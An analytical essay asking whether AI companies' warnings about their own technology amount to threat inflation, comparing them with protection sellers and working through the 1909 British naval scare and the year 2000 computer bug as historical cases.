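# Selling protection from others' threats and warning about one's own product: are AI companies' warnings a case of threat inflation?

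## Two kinds of seller and the argument from exaggerated threats

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sell the technology in the same week that they warn it may kill people. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology. Claude remained on sale that week, and two weeks later Anthropic announced new versions that work up to 30% faster and cost 20% less, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Launches Powerful New Models Ahead of Wall Street Debut* (2026). At its rival OpenAI, the sale and the warning had come on the same day, September 3. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its president called a "generational leap", according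 to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). That morning Allen (2026), in *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, reported that leading figures in AI were warning of more ominous behaviour by AI systems within weeks or months.

Critics regard Anthropic's and OpenAI's warnings as salesmanship. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summarises the charge that the two companies hype their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them as the dominant firms. Arms makers, year-2000 consultants and antivirus firms have also been accused of exaggerating a danger and selling the remedy. Those firms were protection sellers, who warned of a danger that others caused and earned money from the remedy. Anthropic and OpenAI issue maker's warnings, which are statements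 by a producer that its own product, or its own kind of product, is dangerous. The dispute is over whether this difference sets AI companies apart from the older sellers or only changes how they would profit from exaggeration.

### What counts as threat inflation

The vocabulary of threat inflation comes from foreign policy research, and above all from the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to arouse wider or more urgent concern about a threat than "a disinterested analysis would justify". They offer this definition as a baseline and concede that many scholars, including some of their own contributors, find it imperfect.

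Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gives a more exact test. Any assessment of a threat leaves some room for ambiguity, and a cautious analyst may lean toward the darker end of it. Kaufmann calls that ordinary conservatism. Inflation, on this account, shows itself by any one of four signs:

- claims outside the range that disinterested experts would find plausible;
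- worst-case assertions on a whole series of questions that have little to do with one another, a pattern that disinterested analysis would seldom produce;
- a double standard for evidence that favours the alarming reading;
- circular reasoning.

Kaufmann finds all four in the case for war. Officials said that nothing could deter Saddam Hussein, that he was working with al-Qaeda, that he was close to acquiring nuclear weapons and that he already had chemical and biological ones. These are separate questions, and the administration gave the worst-case answer to each. It also treated Hussein's hostile intentions and the weapons as evidence for each other. Yet an official intelligence estimate of October 2002 had concluded that he was unlikely to attack the United States with such weapons unprovoked.

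A shorter definition is enough for comparing commercial sellers. Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger, more likely or nearer than the evidence supports. This definition applies as easily to companies as to governments, and because it omits the word "attempt", it also covers speakers who inflate a threat unintentionally.

Inflation therefore differs from lying, because a speaker can inflate a threat with true statements alone, by choosing which ones to repeat. Kaufmann quotes an unnamed official who said of the Iraqi weapons, "We were not lying", and called it "just a matter of emphasis". A sincere speaker can also inflate a threat. Thrall and Cramer describe motivated biases, which protect a person's ego or rationalise earlier decisions, and which allow leaders who look self-serving to believe in good faith that they are not. Insiders often defend AI companies' warnings by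 vouching for the sincerity of those who give them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was no marketing stunt. If Coxon is right, the builders are not lying, but they could still be overstating the danger.

A speaker inflates a threat by claiming more than the evidence available at the time supports. A danger that never arrives therefore does not prove exaggeration, since the forecaster may have read the evidence correctly and made an honest error. A speaker who claims certainty on thin evidence has exaggerated even if the disaster happens.

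Justified precaution concerns what to do about a danger rather than how likely it is. A one-in-ten chance of catastrophe can warrant burdensome measures, and someone who recommends them while openly stating that probability is not inflating the threat. According to Nolan, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A critic who calls that figure inflated has to show that the evidence supports a lower one. Objecting that the catastrophe will probably not happen is not enough, because Amodei's own estimate already implies that.

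All of this assumes that someone can say what the evidence supports. Thrall and Cramer report that realist scholars, who stress how little states can know about one another's intentions, doubt that anyone can usually do so in advance. In their view, leaders facing an opaque adversary focus on the worst case, and what later seems to be inflation was often a reasonable disagreement about probabilities. The same doubt applies more strongly to AI, because the companies hold much of the relevant evidence. VandeHei and Allen think it reckless not to take insiders seriously, since insiders see models before the public does, but in the same article they call the warnings impossible to validate or appraise.

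### The argument and the objection

Listeners who cannot assess a danger themselves can still consider who is reporting it. The critics argue that interested parties have often exaggerated dangers and that AI companies are interested parties, so listeners should discount what AI companies say about the dangers of AI.

Discounting a seller's warning means giving it less weight than the same warning from a disinterested speaker, without treating it as false. How much less weight it deserves depends on how much more likely the seller is to warn when the danger is real than when it is not.

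Each premise is also incomplete as stated. The historical premise is about interested parties, so a list of exaggerated dangers is not enough to establish it. If people with nothing to sell exaggerate just as often, then money explains little of the exaggeration, and readers should discount alarming forecasts in general. The premise that AI companies are interested parties is plainly true, but it leaves open whether a company with a great deal of money at stake would gain or lose if the public believed in the danger.

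The main objection arises from that gap. A protection seller gains from fear because frightened people buy protection, but a maker should lose from it. Customers have a reason to avoid a product they think may kill them, investors to pay less for the firm, and legislators to restrict the product. If so, a maker's warning is a warning against interest, one that harms the speaker if others believe it, and it deserves more trust than a neutral party's warning would. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) expressed the same intuition some weeks before the prospectus appeared, when it called the possible end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor". Anthropic named some of these business harms itself. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) cites the company's statement that models which developed faster than its safety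 measures could bring regulatory intervention and damage its reputation.

The objection is weaker against AI companies' actual warnings than against an imaginary maker who simply says "do not buy this". *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) points out that a warning of extinction also advertises the technology's power. Much of the alarm also concerns advanced AI in general, so it hurts every maker, while only the one that gives the warning gets credit for candour. A prospectus is poor evidence for either side, because American law requires a company selling shares to disclose the risks to investors, and its lawyers may judge that leaving one out is more dangerous than putting it in. Still, a maker can gain something by warning and lose more, so whether it benefits overall depends on the particulars of each case.

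### What past cases can tell about a new one

Both sides rely on comparisons with earlier warnings. For example, a mechanic doing an oil change might tell a driver that the brakes need replacing. The driver knows nothing about brakes but can ask how such warnings have usually turned out. The past cases used to judge a new one are called the reference class, and the share of them that turned out a given way is the base rate.

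Suppose 100 drivers heard this warning from a garage that also does repairs, and a second mechanic confirmed worn brakes in 60 cases, a base rate of 60%. Suppose also that 90 of 100 warnings from inspectors who do no repairs proved correct. The driver's estimate then differs by 30 percentage points depending on the mechanic's class, even though nobody has looked at the car again. Disputes about reference classes are hard to settle because every case belongs to many classes, and the class that fits most closely usually has the fewest members.

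The driver might want to use these records to estimate whether the brakes are worn, and the 60% gives that estimate. The driver might instead want to judge how far to trust the mechanic, and here the 60% can mislead, because a record of how often warnings came true shows how far to trust a speaker only if we also know how common the danger was to begin with. If 60% of all cars of that age have worn brakes, the mechanic's warning added no information, since warning every customer would have been right just as often. If only 5% of them do, a warning that proves right 60% of the time is very informative, despite the false alarms.

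Writers on AI tend not to separate the two uses of a class. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an undated essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, James Lewis places the fear of AI in a series of panics that all proved wrong. A magazine announced an age of famine in 1964, but the problem that followed was obesity. Writers in the early 1970s thought a population of four billion was unsustainable, and it is now eight billion. Here Lewis uses the class in the first way, to estimate how often such forecasts come true. He then treats it as settled that the AI warnings are false and turns to the motives behind them, one of which is that companies and commentators have discovered that talk of apocalypse wins attention.

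Neither step establishes as much as Lewis wants. Lewis collected only failed forecasts, so the list's base rate of zero results from that selection. One entry is doubtful even as a failure. Lewis sets a pundit's forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions against the seven million deaths from Covid-19, but that forecaster overestimated a real catastrophe. Lewis also exempts nuclear war as a true existential risk, and so admits that the fear of at least one technology was sound. The motives Lewis describes might explain why someone would spread a false warning, but they cannot show that the warning is false, because a true warning would also satisfy the hunger for attention. As far as Lewis tells it, the forecasts of famine and overpopulation came from writers who had no remedy to sell, so they provide little evidence about sellers.

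### Protectors, racketeers and combined sellers

The sellers discussed so far either sell the remedy or make the danger. The sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) described sellers who do both in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*. He notes that the word "protection" can suggest a sturdy roof or an insurance policy, but can equally suggest the local strong man who takes money from merchants to spare them damage he himself threatens to do. A legitimate protector provides a shield people need, has little control over whether the danger appears, and charges no more than competitors do. A racketeer produces "both the danger and, at a price, the shield against it".

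Tilly calls the difference a matter of degree that depends on how real the threat is and how much of it comes from outside. Governments are his main example. He argues that a government is running a protection racket to the extent that the threats it protects its citizens from are imaginary or result from its own activities.

Those two conditions describe separate faults, and they have opposite implications for whether to believe a warning. A seller who invents a danger is exaggerating, but a mobster who tells a shopkeeper that the windows may break is telling the truth, and the shopkeeper is right to believe him. One critic might say that AI companies make up the danger to sell software, and another that they are recklessly creating it. Both accuse the companies of something like a racket, but the second critic has to accept that the warning is broadly correct.

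A combined seller is a firm that both creates a danger and sells the remedy for it, whatever its intentions. The term is more neutral than "racketeer", which implies a crime and a plan. The garage that fitted bad brakes and charges to replace them is a combined seller, even if the mechanic was only careless. Part of AI companies' business comes close to this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (September 2026) presents a single model under two names. The company sells Fable 5.1 generally and restricts Mythos 5.1 to a programme for trusted users, with safeguards designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Nolan reports that its prospectus lists malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure among the possible misuses of its models. Ortutay observes that Anthropic also presents its sale of shares as a step toward reducing the risks it sees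 in AI.

An AI developer is only partly like Tilly's racketeer. The racketeer makes threats in order to collect payment, and he can stop the damage whenever he chooses. Most customers buy an AI model to write code or answer questions rather than for protection, and a developer that stopped tomorrow would leave its rivals' models in place. It may also be unable to stop the danger, and the most serious warnings are about that possibility.

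### Four questions for each case

Seven cases bear on the argument. Four predate AI: the British naval scare of 1909, the year 2000 computer bug, the Michelangelo computer virus, and Philip Morris's sale of a safer substitute for cigarettes. The other three are the 2023 statement on extinction and the call for licences, the withholding of GPT-2 and Claude Mythos as too dangerous to release, and the warnings of 2026 as AI companies prepared to sell shares. Asking the same four questions about each case can show how the seller's interest affected what the seller said. Well-known cases like these cannot supply a base rate, for the same reason that Lewis's list cannot.

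A protection seller warns of a danger that others create, while a maker warns of a danger from its own product. A case can be mixed, as when a firm warns about the whole industry it belongs to.

If a product's maker also sells the remedy, the case belongs with the combined sellers, and the objection that makers lose by warning needs qualification.

If people believe a seller's warning, the seller can gain in two ways. Fear can raise the price of the remedy, or it can lead to a burden, such as a licence, that weighs less on the seller than on its competitors. These gains correspond to tribute and protection rent, a distinction Tilly borrows from the economic historian Frederic Lane. A prince who can hold off enemies for 50 million pounds but collects 75 million in taxes for the purpose keeps 25 million as tribute. A merchant who pays 10 pounds toward that defence, while foreign competitors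 pay their own princes 15 for theirs, gains a protection rent of 5 pounds.

Kaufmann's study of Iraq suggests that access to the facts is not enough to check a seller's claims unless there is someone the public will believe over the seller. The information that refuted nearly all of the administration's claims was available before the war, some of it outside the government. But the administration controlled the intelligence agencies and chose which findings to publicise, the White House had more authority than its critics, and the press and the opposition did not do the checking that democratic theory expects of them.

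## The British naval scare of 1909 and the arms maker who raised it

In early 1909 many people in Britain came to believe that Germany was secretly building battleships quickly enough to overtake the Royal Navy within three years. Herbert Hall Mulliner, managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works, had been telling officials since 1906 that Krupp, Germany's main maker of heavy naval guns, was enlarging its factories. Coventry made the same kind of equipment and wanted orders for it, so Mulliner was a clear case of a protection seller. Later critics of the arms trade held him responsible for the scare, but the Admiralty's papers suggest that he played a smaller part.

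### What Mulliner knew

Politicians compared the two navies by counting dreadnoughts, the large new type of battleship named after HMS *Dreadnought*, together with the new battle cruisers. The heavy guns and their mountings, the machinery that carries and turns them, took the longest to make. The historian Matthew Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, explains that the turrets took longer to complete than the ship beneath them. A country with many shipyards still could not build a fleet quickly without a large ordnance industry, so the Admiralty paid close attention to Krupp.

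Mulliner understood this equipment. According to *H. H. Mulliner* in Grace's Guide, he had run a business in Birmingham that made scientific measuring instruments and tools for producing the more complicated parts of guns. He became managing director at Coventry in 1905, when three shipbuilding firms took joint ownership of the works to produce naval guns. In May 1906 he wrote to General Hadden at the War Office, who passed the letter to the Admiralty. He reported that Krupp was greatly expanding its plant at Essen and had installed machinery that could only be meant for making more heavy guns and mountings, and he gave details of the lathes, cranes and roller paths.

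The expansion was real. Seligmann reports that Krupp spent more than 28 million marks on its Essen plant between 1903 and 1908, and that the plant grew by about five acres a year. But the Admiralty had known of the building work since 1905, probably from its naval attaché in Berlin, whom Krupp had shown round the plant. It also knew that Mulliner sold arms. Captain Henry Jackson, the Controller of the Navy, wrote on the letter: "A confirmation of this intelligence from an unprejudiced source is desirable."

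The next attaché, Commander Philip Dumas, supplied that confirmation. He visited Essen in 1906 and again in 1907, when he learned that Krupp was building two workshops of 22,000 square metres each for German government orders alone. Mulliner sent more news in July 1908, and Captain Slade, the director of naval intelligence, noted that it merely confirmed what the navy had already heard.

### How the alarm reached the cabinet

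By then Slade thought that Germany could lay down eight or nine battleships a year, against a British maximum of six. This caused no crisis, because Germany had published a building timetable and seemed to be keeping to it. Then in October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that builders already had orders for two battleships that were not due until April 1909. Captain Herbert Heath, who had succeeded Dumas, confirmed the story.

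The Admiralty again wanted a second source and turned to Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who had become a senior manager at the arms firm Vickers. Dawson went to Germany in February 1909. At a yard in Hamburg he saw no warships beyond those already known, but he saw workers assembling material for one they had not yet begun. The Schichau yard in Danzig refused to let him in, so he walked out on the ice in front of it. From there he saw that work had started on the keel of a battleship whose contract was not due until 1 April.

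Seligmann points out that the Admiralty trusted Dawson but not Mulliner. Yet Dawson's firm, Vickers, also had a great deal to gain, as one of only two firms from which the Admiralty had bought mountings for 12-inch guns, according to Hansard (1909), the official record of Parliament. The navy had therefore discounted one arms manufacturer's story and then checked it with another manufacturer. Dawson's report was still accurate. At the end of March, Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, admitted to the German parliament that he had promised contracts for two ships months early.

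Mulliner eventually spoke to ministers. The Gisborne Times (1909) reported his later claim that a series of interviews in February had led the government to accept his conclusions. *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, on the campaigning website Arming All Sides, dates his meeting with the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, to 3 March and says it had a profound effect on policy.

The dates in Seligmann's account make this unlikely. On 15 January the Sea Lords, the senior officers on the Admiralty's board, signed a statement vouching that the German acceleration was real, and they let it be known that they would resign together if ministers ignored them. Four days later one of them predicted in a private letter that Germany would have 17 dreadnoughts by April 1912 and might have 21, two numbers that soon became famous. Mulliner may have helped to persuade ministers who were still hesitating, but the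 Admiralty had made its case before he arrived.

That case divided the cabinet. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill wanted to hold spending down and resisted a large programme for months. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, had come to the job as an advocate of economy but now risked his career by arguing for more ships.

### The forecasts and the ships

On 16 March 1909 McKenna asked the House of Commons for £35,142,700, an increase of £2,823,200 on the year before, which included money to start four dreadnoughts. He also asked for power to order guns, armour and materials for another four, so that Britain could have 20 by the spring of 1912 if Germany sped up its shipbuilding. Hansard records four different forecasts of the German fleet's size in spring 1912, the highest from Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition.

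| Speaker | German dreadnoughts by April 1912 | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Asquith | 13 | None: "13 is a certainty" |
| McKenna and Asquith | 17 | Germany speeds up its programme |
| Balfour | 21 | Germany starts eight ships in 1909, as he believed it had in 1908 |
| Balfour | 25 | Germany also starts four more in April 1910 |

Germany had ten, according to Seligmann, and did not reach 21 until after war broke out in 1914. (Arming All Sides gives nine for 1912.) Even the number Asquith called certain was 30% too high, and Balfour's highest figure was two and a half times the real one.

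The forecasters were wrong mainly about how long ships took to build. Balfour assumed that both countries could finish a dreadnought in two years, though he conceded that recent British ships had taken up to five months longer. Asquith had told the House a year earlier that the Germans needed 30 months, but he now withdrew that reassurance because German yards and gun-mounting works had grown so much. German yards actually took 36 to 40 months. Seligmann blames the German navy's cumbersome purchasing system, with its hasty design changes and late inspections, and an armour-plate monopoly that rarely delivered on time. Mulliner was right that Krupp could make more guns and mountings, but these could not speed up ships that were waiting for armour.

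British officials had little direct evidence on this point. According to Hansard, Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the Commons later that month that Germany did not yet have a single dreadnought in commission, so nobody could have timed the building of one from start to finish. The Admiralty instead inferred the speed of German building from the excellent factories its informants had seen.

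Grey, the foreign secretary, was answering a motion of censure. The opposition wanted the government to order all eight ships at once, and its supporters took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". Arthur Lee, who moved the motion, used idle factories as an argument for more ships, complaining that British firms could make 45,000 tons of armour a year but had received orders for less than 15,000 tons in two years. Grey replied that the "doubtful point" was Britain's capacity to make gun mountings, which were Mulliner's product, and that the Admiralty had already arranged for manufacturers to enlarge their plant.

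By the end of July the government had also committed to the extra four ships. In early August, according to Hansard, an opposition speaker objected that work on them would not start until the following April.

### Secret informants and a denial nobody could use

Neither the public nor most members of Parliament could test any of these claims. McKenna said only that he was "informed" that German firms were collecting materials and making guns for four more ships. When the government objected that German yards could not produce 25 dreadnoughts in time, Balfour answered that his own information was different. Lee said he had consulted the "quarters best qualified to know" how fast British yards could deliver eight ships. He did not name them, but the people best qualified to know would have included the firms hoping to build the ships.

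Germany could have corrected the forecasts, but its assurances had little influence. Asquith told the House that he believed the German government's express declaration that it would not accelerate its programme. Lee said that he believed it too, but he thought it made no difference. He argued that governments change their minds and a battleship takes two years to build, so Britain had to prepare for what Germany could do, whatever Germany said it intended.

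Tirpitz's admission made matters worse. He explained that he had promised the two contracts early to get a better price, that one yard had begun work to avoid dismissing its men, and that he still expected delivery 36 months after the official contract date. His account was broadly true, but he had previously denied ordering any ships ahead of schedule, and Admiral Fisher, the First Sea Lord, concluded that "we must have a large margin against lying!" Heath likewise took the Schichau yard's refusal to admit him as a sign that it had something to hide. The British would have had difficulty telling an honest German denial from a dishonest one. The two ships did not enter service early, but Parliament had to vote on the money years before this was known.

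### Who got the orders

Coventry did not profit at once. In July a member of Parliament complained that the firm had no orders for heavy mountings and that valuable plant was standing idle. McKenna replied, according to Hansard, that he had placed a trial order for guns and would consider mountings "when the need arises". Hansard also shows that less than two weeks later the Admiralty had invited Coventry to tender for turrets. On 20 August, more than three years after Mulliner's first letter, the Admiralty placed a conditional order for mountings. McKenna disclosed the order in October, in an answer printed in Hansard.

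Mulliner had already left. At the start of August, the Otago Witness report *Extensions at Krupp's* (1909) called him the "late director" of the works. According to *Arming All Sides*, the government could not be seen to reward a firm whose head had lobbied it so openly, so Mulliner resigned with a generous payoff, Rear Admiral Bacon replaced him, and large orders soon followed. The parliamentary answers do not establish why he left, but their dates are consistent with this account.

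Mulliner's warning also helped his competitors. Fear of the German fleet raised demand for every British gunmaker's products, and the Admiralty already had two suppliers of heavy mountings. Mulliner lost his position at Coventry before the firm won its order.

### What critics and historians made of the affair

From August 1909 Mulliner publicised his own part in letters to the press, saying that he had warned the Admiralty in 1906 and been ignored. The first people to use his story were those who thought the government had listened to him too little. As late as 1911 Lord Charles Beresford, an admiral who sat in Parliament, asked why the Admiralty, if it had known in May 1906 that Germany could speed up its warship building, had not told the cabinet. McKenna answered, according to Hansard (1911), that Germany did not have this ability in 1906.

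Critics of the arms trade drew the opposite lesson. In 1914 the Labour politician Philip Snowden mocked ministers for receiving a commercial traveller in Downing Street. Twenty years later Rhys Davies proposed a ban on the private manufacture of arms and called the Coventry case the "classical illustration" of why one was needed. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that Mulliner had persuaded the Admiralty that Germany was accelerating, and that the cabinet had trusted a salesman over its own paid advisers. Arming All Sides recounts that Lord Noel-Baker still cited the affair in 1979 as a warning against exaggerating Soviet armaments.

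Davies had the relationship backwards. The government's own advisers were pressing their warnings on the cabinet, and they had distrusted the salesman. If anyone's exaggeration had an effect, it was the Admiralty's. Like the arms maker, the Admiralty had an interest in the alarm, since a larger threat meant a larger budget. Some historians suspect it of exaggerating deliberately. Seligmann cites Nicholas Lambert, who argues that the pre-war Admiralty exploited public fear of Germany for political and budgetary advantage, and others who point out that no acceleration took place.

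Seligmann answers that the navy believed what it said. The Sea Lords used the same figures in private as ministers did in public, and an internal survey of 1913, long after the scare, still stated as fact that Germany had allotted the two contracts in the autumn of 1908. Tirpitz's admission also shows that the intelligence about early orders was correct, so Lloyd George was wrong to dismiss it as "contractors' gossip".

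This evidence suggests that the Admiralty did not invent the threat, but sincere officials can still inflate one. Seligmann himself writes that the Admiralty's officials consistently put the worst possible interpretation on news from Germany. He thinks this was probably prudent, because Tirpitz had just done what he had always denied doing. That defence works well for the four extra ships as McKenna first proposed them in March, because he presented them as insurance against what he described as a possibility. It works less well for Asquith's certainty about 13 ships, or for Balfour's two-year building time, because no German yard had yet completed a dreadnought. The alarm about German capacity was reasonable on the evidence of 1909, but several of the numbers politicians attached to it were not.

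## The year 2000 computer bug

Forecasts that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 are harder to check than those of 1909, which historians could test by counting German battleships. Organisations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on preventing the failures, so when little went wrong, outsiders could not easily tell whether engineers had removed the danger or it had been small all along. The fault was real, and some of the firms that sold the repair had also created it. But consultants and software firms earned a great deal from the repairs, and many people came to believe they had invented the problem.

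### Two digits for the year

Storage was expensive in the 1960s and 1970s, so programmers saved space by recording years with two digits. A program that wrote 1998 as 98 would write 2000 as 00, and might read that as 1900 and then calculate or compare dates incorrectly. In January 2000, the payroll software at the German Opera in Berlin treated a child born in 1995 as 95 years old and denied the parents a family subsidy. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who had led Deloitte & Touche's international year-2000 consulting business, gives this example in his lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017).

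The bug caused problems before 2000 because many programs handle future dates. Hancock Rothert & Bunshoft's *Y2K Lawsuit Summaries (continued)* (1999) describes the first lawsuit over the bug, which a grocery near Detroit filed in August 1997. According to the complaint, its cash registers crashed repeatedly when customers paid with cards that had 00 in the date. The manufacturer paid $250,000 to settle.

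Experts had most reason to expect trouble in business software, much of it written decades earlier in the programming language COBOL for large central computers called mainframes. In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) describes how the claim of a problem then spread to personal computers and later to electronic devices of all kinds. A 1998 House of Commons Library briefing listed lifts, vending machines, fax machines, safes and vehicles among the equipment at risk.

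The forecasts of social collapse depended on extending the problem from software to chips. A company could rewrite its accounting program, but nobody could have replaced every chip in the power grid and the water supply within two years. Quiggin thinks the chips were unlikely to matter because many devices lose the date whenever someone changes the battery, so a device that could not work without the right date would already have failed.

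Thomas took the chips more seriously. He cites a British government report that about 5% of embedded systems, meaning computers built into other equipment, failed tests for the year 2000, and he recalls Heathrow telling him it would have to close if its lifts stopped. Later tests mostly supported Quiggin. Kraft, the food company, tested 832 industrial controllers and found that only a tenth used dates. Of those, 4% had a fault, or about three controllers. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) records that forecasters still expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail in early 1999, but only 0.001% by the last quarter of that year.

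### What the repairs cost

Nobody kept full accounts of the spending. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), written for the US Department of Commerce, estimated US spending at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident. The Senate committee used the same total and attributed $8.5 billion of it to the federal government. *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* (Goodwin, 2000) put the cost in Britain at £20 billion over three years. Quiggin cites an official figure of A$12 billion for Australia but suspects it is too high, because the federal government budgeted only A$544 million for its own programme and checked its systems more thoroughly than most.

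Worldwide figures vary more. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under the United Nations, estimated that private organisations had spent $200 billion. Thomas gives a total of $300 billion to $500 billion but admits the evidence is poor.

The market research company International Data Corporation (IDC) estimated that exaggeration of the bug had cost $70 billion worldwide through unnecessary repairs and contingency planning, as Barton reported in *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers*. That is between 14% and 23% of the total, using Thomas's range. So even a firm that complained publicly about hype appears to have thought that most of the money was reasonably spent.

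### The case that most of it was wasted

Quiggin disagrees. He concedes that the repairs prevented some minor problems and brought some side benefits, but argues that most of the money spent specifically on the bug was wasted. His main evidence is that little went wrong even where people had barely prepared. Italy's official committee did not meet until February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. Many small businesses and schools in richer countries did nothing. In November 1999 a British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, but neither country had serious trouble.

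Defenders of the spending answered that the critics had the Italian figures wrong. Goodwin reported that the £1.6 million the critics gave for Italy's government spending covered only the running costs of its coordination office. This correction came from GartnerGroup, a consultancy that advised clients on the bug, but IDC also thought Italy had spent far more, and estimated its public and private spending at $2.5 billion. Thomas reproduces figures from the Cooperation Center that put this at $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The number of lines is a rough measure of how much technology a country had. Italy therefore did prepare for the bug, but it spent about half as much per line as the United States and did about as well.

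Bulgaria is a better example for Quiggin, because the Cooperation Center puts Bulgarian spending at only $2 on the same measure. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's readiness commission, told Barton that such countries depended much less on computers. Quiggin accepts this explanation for very poor countries with few computers but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that, on the standard account of the bug, countries that still relied on old mainframes and programs should have suffered most.

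Another explanation from the Cooperation Center was that late starters paid less for repairs. In 1996 repairs to mainframe software cost $1 to $2 for each line of code. Automated tools later cut this to a few cents, and those who began late also knew which kinds of equipment they could ignore. Quiggin asks why Australia did not wait too. A few countries had to start early, because somebody had to pay for the first tools and tests, but this does not show that a medium-sized economy such as Australia needed to be one of them.

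Some failures also went unreported. The Senate committee noticed that 32 countries declared no incidents on the Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had reported many. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, told the Senate that people abroad had been "simply embarrassed about their Y2K problems", according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Countries may have hidden many small failures, but they could hardly have hidden a collapsed power grid or banking system.

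Quiggin's second argument uses the industry's own forecast. Gartner had estimated that 35% of all failures would occur during 1999, as accounting systems entered the 2000 financial year. The remaining 65%, nearly twice as many, would come later. Quiggin found no reports that any critical system had failed during 1999, so Gartner's ratio implied that none would fail later either.

This is a strong objection to the forecasts of catastrophe, but the calculation assumes that the failures of 1999 were representative of those to come. Accounting programs process future dates and so tend to fail early, whereas a controller that reads only the current date would fail at midnight on 31 December. Repairs had also prevented some failures in 1999. Quiggin's conclusion is therefore about whether further repairs were worthwhile, and is not evidence that the earlier ones were useless.

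A warning counts as inflated only if it went beyond the evidence available at the time. Quiggin says that the evidence was sufficient early in 1999 and decisive by the middle of the year. But Brown and Campbell estimate that Americans had been spending about $30 billion a year since 1997, so even if every American organisation had changed course on 1 January 1999, together they would have saved at most about $30 billion of the $100 billion. Quiggin needs his more general arguments to show that people should have known better in 1997. The best of them is that simple date programs must often have handled leap years wrongly since the 1960s without causing any disaster that the public noticed.

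### Repairing faults as they appeared

Quiggin's alternative was "fix on failure", in which an organisation would repair a few vital systems in advance and leave the rest until something broke, as people do with most software errors. The final report of the American president's council on the bug said that over 70% of companies surveyed before the new year had already experienced failures linked to the date, and that the public knew about almost none of them. The council used this to explain why small businesses had little trouble in January. Quiggin replies that these companies had shown that fix on failure worked.

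Nathan Williams, who had worked for a firm that checked programs for the bug, gave similar evidence in a comment on Quiggin's blog post *The misallocation of scepticism* (John Q, 2006). Williams had seen about 10,000 separate date errors in eight months. Most would not have crashed a computer, and Williams concluded that they were "just noise" compared with the errors that businesses dealt with all the time. Another commenter objected that if many systems had failed at once, companies would have been bidding against one another for the same few programmers.

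A more serious difficulty is that some faults are hard to notice. Thomas describes a program called PathLAN, which nine British hospitals used to assess the risk that a pregnant woman's baby would have Down's syndrome. From January 2000 it miscalculated the mothers' ages. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with the condition.

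Quiggin's policy would have exempted a few vital systems that must respond continuously, such as an aeroplane's navigation. PathLAN was not obviously one of them, because a laboratory can wait a day for a result. The exemption should have depended on whether anyone would notice a wrong answer before it did harm. With that change, the policy would still have spared most shops and offices from examining their programs in advance, but hospitals, banks and tax authorities would have had to examine many more.

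### Judging a warning that people acted on

Engineers who worked on the repairs say their work is the reason so little went wrong in January 2000. Bob Hammersley, a manager at the supermarket chain Sainsbury's, told Goodwin that without the work, its tills and much of its supply chain would have stopped. Thomas lists other faults that engineers found in time. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. BP said that an error it found on its oil platforms justified the cost of its whole programme. The US Coast Guard found faults that would have disabled ships' steering.

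Thomas and managers defending large budgets are interested witnesses, since Thomas sold such repairs for a living and the managers had spending to justify. Quiggin also had a position to defend, because he had published sceptical articles in 1999. Accounts of what failed are inconsistent too. Thomas counts 15 nuclear reactors that shut down at the new year, Goodwin refers to safety systems failing at ten nuclear power stations, and the Senate committee's summary mentions only problems at one plant abroad, none of which affected safety.

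The Cooperation Center concluded that, because the repairs had succeeded, the full extent of the danger "will never be known". That is partly true, but the same argument would excuse any exaggerated warning that people had acted on. Logan's reply to IDC has the same weakness. He compared complaints about the cost with regretting a fire insurance premium because the house did not burn down. Logan is right that a quiet January does not show that the precautions were foolish. But homeowners can judge their premium against the known frequency of fires, and there was no such record for the year 2000 bug.

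The best way around this problem is to look at tests run before anything was repaired. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at a Michigan car plant to 31 December 1999. The security system locked everyone in or out, and the employees' time clocks failed. In mid-1998 a Swedish power company did the same with the computers at a nuclear reactor, and the reactor shut down safely. These tests revealed real faults in important places, but the effects were far less serious than the end of civilisation.

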